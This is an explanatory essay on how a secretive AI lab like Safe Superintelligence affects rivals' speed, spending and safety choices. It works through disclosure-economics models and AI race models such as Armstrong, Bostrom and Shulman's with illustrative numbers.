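# Do secretive AI labs that ship no products speed up or slow down their rivals?

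## What a secretive lab hides and what counts as racing

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Most of them sell access to their models, so outsiders can judge a model by using it. A secretive lab is a funded developer that neither publishes its results nor releases products, which leaves outsiders no way to measure its progress. The leading current example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in 2024. Competitors have to guess how far such a lab has got, and their guesses may affect how fast and how carefully they work.

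Secrecy affects rivals' pace only if it changes what they believe and that belief changes what they do. Both steps are uncertain. Rivals who see nothing might imagine a breakthrough, or might assume there is nothing to see. A rival who thinks the lab is far ahead might work harder to catch up, or might decide it has already lost and put its money elsewhere. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces models of such discouraged laggards back to the 1980s.

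### Three things a lab can keep to itself

People tend to call a lab secretive if it publishes no research, sells no product, or reveals nothing about what its systems can do, but a lab can do any one of these without the others. A company that sells a chatbot may say nothing about how it built it. A university group publishes its methods but sells nothing. A company can also announce that an unreleased model has solved a hard problem. Rivals then learn roughly how capable the model is, but they don't get access to it or learn how it was built.

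In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", including source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, distinguishes technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). Rivals can use the technical kind to build their own systems and the strategic kind to judge how much they need to hurry. Bostrom expected open science and code to tighten the competition, because developers who share the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, which would help society prepare but could, in some models, make the race worse.

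A lab that sells products can still hide how capable its best models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models, especially systems used only in-house. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate it. Of the 20 participants in that study who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. Rivals can therefore infer from a product only the minimum that a lab is capable of.

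Every leading lab is secretive to a degree, usually for commercial reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites trade secrets and the fear that information given to regulators will leak to competitors. But a lab with customers eventually has to reveal what it has built. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this delay as a deployment lag, a fixed time between building a capability and releasing it where others can see it. When a lab sells nothing, outsiders don't know how long the lag is or whether it will end.

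### What rivals can still see

SSI's fundraising is much harder to hide than its research. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), from the Israeli business daily Globes, put the total raised at $7 billion by late August 2026. It also reported more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and listed Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia among the investors. The outlines of computing deals are visible too. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported SSI's July 2026 announcement that an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months. SSI added that its research had become "worth scaling", a claim about progress that contains nothing a competitor could test.

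The founder's reputation is also a signal, and at the start it was almost the only one. The Information described Sutskever's first approach to investors as a request to trust a person when there was no business plan at all. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even investors had received only limited insight into SSI's research.

Information also leaks, though the leaks vary widely in quality. Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, disclosed a launch date for its first model while Sutskever stayed silent. The same article repeated a Toronto researcher's tweet about a startling model from an unnamed company. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting both bring capabilities into the open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements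 About AI Development* (2025), which is about governments checking on each other, adds spies, whistleblowers, official interviews and hacking as sources. A law-abiding company cannot use most of these.

Nearly everything on this list is an input. Outsiders know roughly how many chips and salaries seven billion dollars buys, but the lab's results depend on ideas they have not seen. A rival would most like to know the capability gap, the distance between its own technical progress and the lab's, and it cannot work that out from the inputs. States have the same problem, even though they have more spies than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues, about the United States and China, that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about who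 is ahead.

### Speed, spending and risk

Racing means working faster, spending more, or taking more risk than one would without a rival. These are three measures, and they do not have to move together. Take an invented company that plans nine months of development and three months of safety testing, at $100 million a month. It hears that a secretive lab may be close to a breakthrough. It could react in several ways:

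| Reaction | Time to release | Total spending | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 12 months | $1.2 billion | as planned |
| Cut testing from three months to one | 10 months | $1.0 billion | higher |
| Double monthly spending to finish development in six months | 9 months | $1.5 billion | about as planned |
| Add protection against theft of the model | 14 months | $1.5 billion | lower |

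The company that cut its testing did what people who worry about AI races fear most, but someone who saw only its accounts would think it had relaxed. The company that paid for protection against theft seems to be racing if judged by its spending, and doing the opposite if judged by its speed.

The research literature has the same problem, because researchers measure different things. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reviews the first models of research races, from around 1980, which used a single investment decision to represent the intensity and speed of research. In a later model of AI development, by Armstrong and colleagues, each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed. One study could therefore find that secrecy reduces investment and another that it reduces safety, and both could be right.

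The risk of disaster can continue even after companies stop developing AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose a speed from zero (pausing) to one (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one. The danger depends on the distance *D* = *A* − *X*, where *A* is the leading firm's capability and *X* is the level that safety research can handle. There is no risk when *D* is zero or negative. When *D* is positive there is some risk, and it does not fall as *D* grows. If both firms pause while *D* is positive, the risk continues until safety research catches up, which takes *D*/*g*. If *D* is 1 and *g* is one half per year, the risk lasts for two years after both firms pause. Development has no direct cost in this model, so the model does not cover spending. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes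 from development itself and ends when both firms stop.

The word "racing" can also mislead, because Fudenberg and Koh use it for full speed whatever the reason. A company that would go at full speed even without competitors is not reacting to anybody, so its speed can't be attributed to a secretive lab. Isolating the effect of competition requires a baseline, and a good one from *Racing to Ruin* is the point where a monopolist would stop because the percentage gain in profit from one more step no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. In the basic model, two competing firms never stop before that point, and any distance they go beyond it is due to competition.

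### Compared with what?

A secretive lab's effect on its rivals also depends on whether we compare it with the same lab publishing its progress, the same lab selling products, or no such lab at all.

The lab can affect its rivals through their beliefs about its progress. It also competes with them for staff, chips and capital, however secretive it is. SSI's deal with Nvidia, for instance, gives it access to the Vera Rubin platform, a generation of hardware that OpenAI is also using, according to Dina. But the lab doesn't compete for customers, because it ships no products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the effect of that competition with a profit formula. A firm with capability *A*ᵢ, facing a rival with capability *A*ⱼ, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where α > β > 0. If β is one half, a one-unit advance by the rival cuts the firm's profit by about 39%. When Fudenberg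 and Koh add hidden work to the model, a capability affects profits only once the rival has deployed it, so a lab that never deploys takes no customers from its rivals.

| The secretive lab compared with | Beliefs about its progress | Staff, chips and capital | Customers | Ideas rivals can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same lab publishing | Rivals guess instead of reading | Much the same, though hiring may be harder | No difference | Rivals lose them |
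| The same lab selling products | Rivals guess instead of testing | Much the same, but it needs more outside money | Rivals keep theirs | Little difference |
| No such lab | Rivals have one more competitor to guess about | Rivals face one more bidder | No difference | Little difference |

Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build a reputation, and that this probably matters most to the most capable young researchers. A secretive lab may therefore draw fewer people away from its rivals than it would if it published, unless it compensates with money or a famous founder.

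The net result of these effects can depend on what the secretive lab is compared with. Suppose, with made-up but plausible numbers, that a rival would reach some milestone in 24 months if the lab did not exist. The rival loses a few researchers to the lab, which delays it by one month, but worry about what the lab might have speeds it up by three, so it finishes in 22. If the lab had published its methods, the rival could have borrowed them and finished in 19. If the lab had sold a product, everyone would have seen that the product was mediocre, and the rival would have finished in 23. The secretive lab has therefore sped its rival up compared with not existing, sped it up slightly compared with selling a product, and slowed it down compared with publishing. People who disagree about whether secrecy accelerates AI may simply have different comparisons in mind.

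Compared with a world without such a lab, one more competitor also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Bostrom argued that when there are more developers near the frontier, it is harder for all of them to coordinate and more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. But he also listed cross-holdings of stock among the measures that ease competitive pressure, since a company that owns part of its rival gains something if the rival wins. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns part of SSI.

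### Games and equilibria

Much of the thinking about such situations uses game theory. A game describes who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and how much each gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for anyone, and the players need not have agreed to it.

Here is a small example, with two labs that each either race or go slowly. Lab A's payoff stands first in each cell.

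| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by doing what B does. If B goes slowly, going slowly gives A a payoff of 3 rather than 2, and if B races, racing gives A 1 rather than 0. The same holds for B, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both labs go slowly and one in which both race. Both labs prefer the slow one, but if both are racing, either would do worse by slowing down alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find this pattern when the danger is high relative to the profit from further development. Each firm then wants to stop if and only if the other does.

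Now suppose A cannot see what B is doing, and thinks there is a probability *p* that B is racing. Going slowly gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*), and racing gives it 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Racing is better whenever *p* is above one half. A's choice therefore depends on its estimate of *p* rather than on what B is actually doing, and A will revise that estimate as evidence comes in (by Bayesian updating, if it reasons well).

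The result depends heavily on the payoffs, which the modeller has to assume. If a lab racing alone gets 4 instead of 2, racing beats going slowly whatever the other lab does. The only equilibrium is then for both to race and get 1 each, though both would get 3 by going slowly. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave this way when the danger is low relative to the profits. With the payoff of 4, A races at every value of *p*, whether B is secretive or publishes everything.

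## What rivals can infer from a lab's silence

Rivals may still learn something from the silence of a lab that publishes and sells nothing, if they have some idea of which labs keep quiet and why. Economists worked out much of the theory around 1980 for markets in which sellers know more about their goods than customers do. They first concluded that silence would not last, because customers would assume that a silent seller had nothing good to report.

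### Why silence can look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because with even one apple he could have said so and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he may as well state the true one.

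Economists call this unraveling, since the sellers with the best goods disclose first and the rest follow. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the process with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to reveal their grades. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

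*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) found the same for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If AI labs were in the salesman's position, rivals could infer that a silent lab had no results worth showing.

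Secretive labs are mostly not in that position, because it requires statements that outsiders can easily check. Grossman's example of a checkable statement is the weight of a diamond, which he contrasts with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Outsiders learn no more from a claim they can't check than from silence, and SSI's announcement that its research had become "worth scaling" is closer to the doctor's boast. Milgrom's buyer must also be able to notice that something is missing. The speaker must also want the audience to think well of it. A lab wants that from investors and recruits, but it may prefer its rivals to think it is making no progress.

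### Two reasons to stay silent

Disclosure may hurt a lab, for instance because rivals copy what they are shown. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) reviews models in which disclosure has such a drawback, including one he published in 1983. Suppose a lab's progress is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, the lab gains in proportion to outsiders' estimate of its progress, and disclosure reduces that gain by *c* points. A lab with progress *T* gets *T* − *c* if it discloses. If all labs below *T* stay silent, their average progress is *T*/2, so outsiders credit a silent lab with *T*/2. The lab is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

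If a lab loses 10 by speaking, labs above 20 speak and the silent ones average 10, so silence is still a very bad sign. If it loses 30, the silent ones average 30. If it loses 50 or more, no lab speaks, and outsiders keep their initial estimate, an average of 50. A lab with no customers to impress and an easily copied method may well be close to this last case.

The other reason is that outsiders may not know whether a lab has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. In the version that Smith works through, some managers haven't learned anything yet and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that half of all labs have no result to report, using the same scale from 0 to 100 but with no cost of speaking. Labs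 with results above 41 then speak, and outsiders rate a silent lab at 41. If only a tenth of labs have no result, that rating falls to 24. If nine tenths have none, it rises to 49, just below the average of all labs.

This describes a research lab rather well, since a team that has staked everything on one new approach may not know for years whether it works, and a rival can't tell "no result yet" from "a disappointing result". *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) uses a related model and finds that when investors learn bad news on their own, managers may come forward to show that things are not as bad as feared. So if a damaging rumor about a lab spreads and the lab still says nothing, its rivals have somewhat more reason to believe the rumor.

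### When the leaders hide

In these models silence is never good news, because everyone wants to look strong. That can change when competitors are also listening. In Smith's lecture, what a firm discloses depends on whether its good news is good or bad for its competitors. A firm will gladly announce news that makes competitors produce less, and will hide news that makes them produce more. An AI breakthrough is both kinds of news, since rivals might be discouraged to learn that a lab has a year's head start, but they would all benefit from learning that a certain kind of training works. The lab would find it hard to convince them of its head start without giving away some of the method.

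Verrecchia describes how unraveling can then run in the opposite direction. A competitor may take a firm's silence as a sign that the market is promising, and expand. If that hurts the silent firm, it has a reason to reveal that the market is less promising than the competitor thinks. By the same logic, a lab that was behind and wanted its rivals to calm down would say so. But investors and recruits would hear it too, which gives a weak lab good reason to keep quiet. Rivals therefore can't treat silence as proof of strength.

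Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, modeled a leader that has reached a halfway result before its follower. Announcing the result shows that the leader means to continue, which may scare the follower off, but the follower can also learn from the result. When competition for the final product is weak, development costs are moderate, and the follower could learn a good deal, the leader silently drops the project if the result is poor, announces a promising result, and conceals a very good one. Silence in this case can therefore mean that the leader has quit or that it has a very good result. When competition is strong, the leader always continues and never announces anything. The follower works this out and often leaves the race.

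In other models, too, leaders have reasons for secrecy. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that firms conceal breakthroughs when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects those who were already using a technology when someone else patented it. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms reveal a halfway success only if it comes early in the race, and no firm reveals one after a certain time. The prize in AI is very large, so a rival would be unwise to assume that a silent lab has failed.

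### One hundred imaginary labs

Silence can be bad news, good news or no news for a rival, depending on which labs keep silent. In an invented example, 20 of 100 comparable labs are far ahead of the rival, 30 are level with it and 50 are behind. Labs that speak reveal their true position. The rival knows these proportions, which are its prior, but not which group a particular lab belongs to. When it sees that the lab is silent, it revises its beliefs.

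| Who stays silent | Silent labs: far ahead, level, behind | Chance that a silent lab is far ahead | Chance that it is level | Chance that it is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab, as a fixed policy | 20, 30, 50 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Mostly weak labs (20%, 50% and 90% of the three groups) | 4, 15, 45 | 6% | 23% | 70% |
| Mostly strong labs (90%, 50% and 20% of the three groups) | 18, 15, 10 | 42% | 35% | 23% |

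Bayes' rule here amounts to counting what share of silent labs are far ahead. If mostly weak labs keep quiet, 4 of the 64 silent labs are far ahead, or 6%. If mostly strong labs keep quiet, 18 of 43 are, or 42%. The same silence can therefore cut the rival's estimate by two thirds or double it.

A lab that chose secrecy at its founding, before it had any results, is close to the first row. Rivals can infer little from its silence, because it would have been silent whatever its results. They can infer more when a lab that used to publish stops, as Soviet physicists did when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from American journals.

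Even when a lab has a policy of secrecy, rivals can infer more from its silence the longer it lasts, if successful labs eventually abandon such policies. Suppose a silent lab initially has a 20% chance of being far ahead. If 30% of the far-ahead labs that are still silent go public each year, but only 10% of the others do, that chance falls to about 11% after three years of silence.

### Where overestimation comes from

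A rival overestimates silent labs if it believes, on average over comparable cases, that they are further ahead than they are. When mostly strong labs hide, the rival gives every silent lab a 42% chance of being far ahead, double its prior. That estimate is right on average, because 18 of the 43 silent labs are far ahead. The rival worries too much about the other 25 and too little about those 18, and the errors cancel.

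They also cancel across all 100 labs. The 43 silent labs, at 42% each, account for 18 expected leaders, and 2 more have revealed themselves, which adds up to the rival's original estimate of 20. Milgrom's proof uses the general rule that the average of all the revised estimates equals the original estimate. A rival that has a prior that is right on average and updates correctly therefore cannot overestimate on average, however labs decide whether to speak. It can still be badly wrong about one lab, so a company that turns out to have greatly overrated SSI, for example, did not necessarily reason badly.

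Systematic overestimation must have another source, possibly a bias in how rivals interpret silence. Gill also analyzes a follower with "naive inferences", which doesn't ask why the leader has said nothing. In the example, this naive rival leaves its estimate at 20%. If mostly weak labs hide, the right figure is 6%, so the rival's estimate is about three times too high. A suspicious rival can instead read too much into silence that is just a fixed policy, and raise its estimate to 42% when it should have stayed at 20%. But bias can also make rivals complacent. If mostly strong labs hide, the naive rival's 20% is less than half the right figure. Theory alone can't show which mistake people tend to make.

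The second possibility is that the rival starts with a wrong prior. For example, a rival overly impressed by a famous founder might put the chance that the lab is far ahead at 40%, level at 30% and behind at 30%. If the lab stays silent whatever its results, the rival's estimate that it is far ahead stays at 40% indefinitely. Even if mostly weak labs stay silent, correct updating only lowers that estimate to 16%, when the right figure is 6%. Published results would have corrected the mistake at once. The mistake came from the prior, but secrecy kept the rival from discovering it. Secrecy would also have kept a rival that was too dismissive of the lab from discovering its error.

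Finally, a rival may deliberately plan for the worst case. It may believe there is a 20% chance that the lab is far ahead but prepare as if that were certain. This can be sensible. If preparing costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared would cost $10 billion, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%. Such a rival isn't overestimating the lab, although an outsider who saw only its spending might think it was. This becomes a problem if the assumption spreads through the company without being identified as a worst case and colleagues mistake it for a forecast.

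### From beliefs to effort

Even a rival that overestimates a lab won't necessarily work harder. Suppose, again for illustration, that its effort is 10 against a lab that is level with it, 5 against one that is behind, and 4 against one that is far ahead, because it has half given up. It would double its effort if it mistook a lab that was behind for a level one, but cut its effort by more than half if it mistook a level lab for one that was far ahead. A planner who always assumed the lab was far ahead would put in 4, the lowest of the three.

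Suppose the rival is unsure, and its effort is the average of these three numbers, weighted by its beliefs. With the prior of 20%, 30% and 50%, its effort is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.3. If the lab always stays silent, the rival puts in 6.3 whatever the truth is.

| The lab is | Effort if the rival knows | Effort if the lab is silent | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead (20%) | 4 | 6.3 | +2.3 |
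| Level (30%) | 10 | 6.3 | −3.7 |
| Behind (50%) | 5 | 6.3 | +1.3 |

On average, secrecy doesn't change how hard the rival works, once each case is weighted by how often it occurs. The rival works less against a secretive lab that is level with it, which is where it would otherwise have worked hardest, and more against one that is ahead or behind. Anyone who studied only close races or only lopsided ones would therefore mistake one of these effects for the overall effect.

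Informative silence makes little difference to what the rival does here. The rival puts in about 6.1 if mostly weak labs hide and 6.3 if mostly strong ones do, although its estimate of the chance that the lab is far ahead differs by a factor of nearly seven. When strong labs hide, the rival sees a greater chance that the two are level, which encourages it to put in more, and a greater chance that the lab is too far ahead to catch, which discourages it. Other numbers would give a larger difference, but rivals' beliefs can change a lot without much effect on what they do.

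### When the effects don't cancel

The effects of secrecy cancel because effort is a weighted average, and so linear in the rival's beliefs. Real decisions often aren't linear. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she convicts nobody, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30%. If a prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, it flags 60% of defendants, and she convicts them all because half of them are guilty. Her beliefs are right on average in all three cases, but the conviction rate depends on what evidence she sees.

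A company deciding whether to launch a crash program is in a similar position. When it knows where the lab stands, its effort is 4, 10 or 5, as before, for an average of 6.3. When it doesn't know, suppose it launches the program, with an effort of 10, if it sees at least a 25% chance that the lab is level with it, and otherwise keeps to a routine effort of 5. It sees a 30% chance that a silent lab is level with it, so it launches the program every time, and secrecy raises its average effort from 6.3 to 10. If it required a 40% chance, it would never launch the program against a silent lab, and secrecy would lower its average effort to 5.

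Gradual responses can also be nonlinear. A company expands its effort until one more unit would cost as much as the company expects to gain from it. If the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to effort, the response is linear and the uncertain rival puts in 6.3. If that cost rises with the square of effort, as it might when chips and good researchers are scarce, the rival puts in about 6.8, so secrecy speeds it up a little. If the cost rises only with the square root of effort, the rival puts in about 6.1. These effects are small next to that of the crash program, which suggests that large, hard-to-reverse decisions matter more than everyday budget adjustments.

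### What the money says

Rivals of a secretive lab do get one hard number, the amount of money it has raised. How much they can learn from it depends on what the investors knew. Suppose that investors who have examined the research fund 80% of labs that are far ahead and 20% of all others. A rival who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab was far ahead should raise that estimate to 50% after learning that they invested. If the investors have seen nothing, they will fund both kinds of lab at the same rate, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

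SSI's investors had reportedly received only limited insight into its research. They knew Sutskever's record, but so do his competitors, some of whom have worked with him. A competitor who is impressed by both Sutskever and the billions he has raised may be counting the same evidence twice and so overestimating SSI. Nvidia's investment deserves more weight because it had a private look at SSI's research, although Nvidia also profits when labs buy more chips.

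Investors can value a lab very highly without thinking it is ahead. If success would be worth $1 trillion, a 5% chance of it is worth $50 billion, so they could value the lab at that much while believing it will probably fail.

Prices can also mislead because the keenest buyers set them. Milgrom analyzed this "winner's curse" in auctions of oil tracts, where the bidder who overestimates the oil is the most likely to win. Experienced bidders allow for it by bidding less. A funding round is not a sealed-bid auction, but its price also comes from the investors who agreed to pay it, and doesn't reflect the views of those who thought the lab hopeless. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied the sale of a firm to bidders who may or may not know whether the firm has received any information. When few bidders know, making the bidders slightly better informed lowers the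 expected price, so a high price doesn't prove that the buyers knew much.

SSI can spend its seven billion dollars on chips and researchers whether or not its investors judged well, so a rival has better reason to raise its estimate of where SSI will be in two years than of where it is today.

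## Models in which each lab chooses its safety level once

A company that has estimated a hidden lab's capabilities still has to decide how many precautions it can take without falling too far behind. Much of the formal work on that decision builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in its model chooses only a safety level, not how fast to work or how much to spend, and cannot change that level later in response to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which would mean that secrecy reduces it.

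### A race with one winner

Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is how much worse a rival's win is for a team than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if *e* = 1.

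Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which capabilities are unknown (no team knows even its own), private (each team knows only its own) or public (every team knows everyone's). They thought the unknown case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

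In the public case, everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*.

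If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, and the race ends in disaster seven times out of eight. The leader's safety rises to 75% if the gap is 0.6 at the same enmity.

In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, one with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a capability of 1.5 then chooses 83%, whatever its rival's capability. If it learned that the rival was at 1.4, it would drop to 12.5%, and if it learned that the rival was at 0.5, it would rise to 100%. Not knowing therefore lowers this leader's safety level by 17 points when the rival is far behind and raises it by 71 points when the rival is close.

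### Why knowing more can be worse

The formulas also give the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity | µ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes big risks, and it wins only if the other team is weak too. For large µ, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², so doubling µ cuts the risk to a quarter. When capabilities are public, danger requires only that the two teams be close in capability. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ, so doubling µ only halves the risk.

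As Armstrong and colleagues note, the fourth row is an exception, because public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low. The title's claim that information is dangerous is firm only for the unknown case, which is the safest in every row. A secretive lab doesn't create that case, because it hides its progress from others while its rivals still roughly know their own capability. For secretive labs, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the parameter values.

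With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the public case from 10% to 22%. In the private case it lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. At low values of µ, adding teams raises the risk in the private case too.

Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach, effects their formulas leave out. In the 2016 journal version, they offered the result as a guide to safer development only if it holds in more realistic models.

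### The cliff

One reason to doubt this is the winner-takes-all rule. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay written partly with Nuño Sempere, compares the rule to a cliff. If two teams are almost level, the one behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a little safety. Because this adds only a tiny risk of disaster, each team undercuts the other until little safety remains.

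The essay replaces the cliff with a slope, on which a little less safety buys a slightly better chance of winning. A company should then cut safety only if

(relative drop in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of the expected value it loses if the rival wins instead).

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. A shortcut would raise its chance of winning to 52% and lower its chance of safety to 76%. In relative terms, safety falls by 5% and the chance of winning rises by 4%, a ratio of 1.25. As long as a rival's victory is no worse than a disaster, the company would never accept a ratio above 1, so it would reject the shortcut at any level of enmity the model allows. If the shortcut raised the chance of winning to 55%, the ratio would be 0.5, and a company that badly wanted to beat its rival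 would take it.

The right-hand side also depends on how careful the rival is. If the company thinks the rival's AI is much more likely to be safe than its own, it may gain more from losing to the rival than from winning, and should then move resources into safety. A secretive lab hides its precautions along with its capabilities, so a rival that assumes those precautions are weak has more reason to cut its own.

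The essay observes that uncertainty about a rival's capability smooths the cliff much as luck does. This explains much of why secrecy looks so helpful in the original model, since close rivals who can't see each other's capability don't know how much safety they would have to give up to win. If luck already plays a large part in who wins, the cliff is less steep to begin with and secrecy helps less.

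### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked this out in a model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. Capabilities are again uniform between 0 and µ, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level. Better performance now only improves the odds. The chance that state 1 wins is

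exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to the two-team version of Armstrong's.

When capabilities are unknown, both states choose the same safety level, µ/(2*e*[*F*(µ) − *F*(0)]), or 1 if that is smaller. The term in square brackets is the probability that a random capability still lies between 0 and µ after luck raises or lowers it. This probability approaches 1 as the effect of luck disappears. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity *e* of 0.9, the formula gives a safety level of 99% at *m* = 5 and 80% when luck has no effect.

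When capabilities are private, stronger states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. Weaker states choose less, hoping that their rivals are weak too.

When capabilities are public, the safety level each state chooses depends on the gap in capability. Suppose two states know they are equal and both choose safety level *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is *mesε*/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state already had an even chance of winning and its technology would now be less safe. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*em*). With an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals are fully safe at *m* = 2, choose 44% safety at *m* = 5 and 22% at *m* = 10, and take no precautions in Armstrong's limit.

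Solving the same equations for unequal states, again with an enmity of 0.9, shows which races benefit from luck.

| Known gap in capability | Winner's average safety at *m* = 5 | Winner's safety if the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 100% |

Luck makes close races much safer and lopsided ones slightly more dangerous, because a careless laggard now sometimes wins.

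### Two opposite effects of finding out

When capabilities are revealed, therefore, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, since the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard gains little by taking risks. But rivals who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead, and in a very decisive race this can outweigh the added care of rivals who are far apart. As decisiveness falls, close rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, while weak states keep taking risks when capabilities are private because they don't know how far behind they are.

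Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier at *m* = 6, where a lab with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Beyond that point, public information isn't necessarily much worse. With the same µ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas, which describe the limit of perfect decisiveness, give a disaster risk of about 49.5% for both public and private information, compared with 20% in the unknown case.

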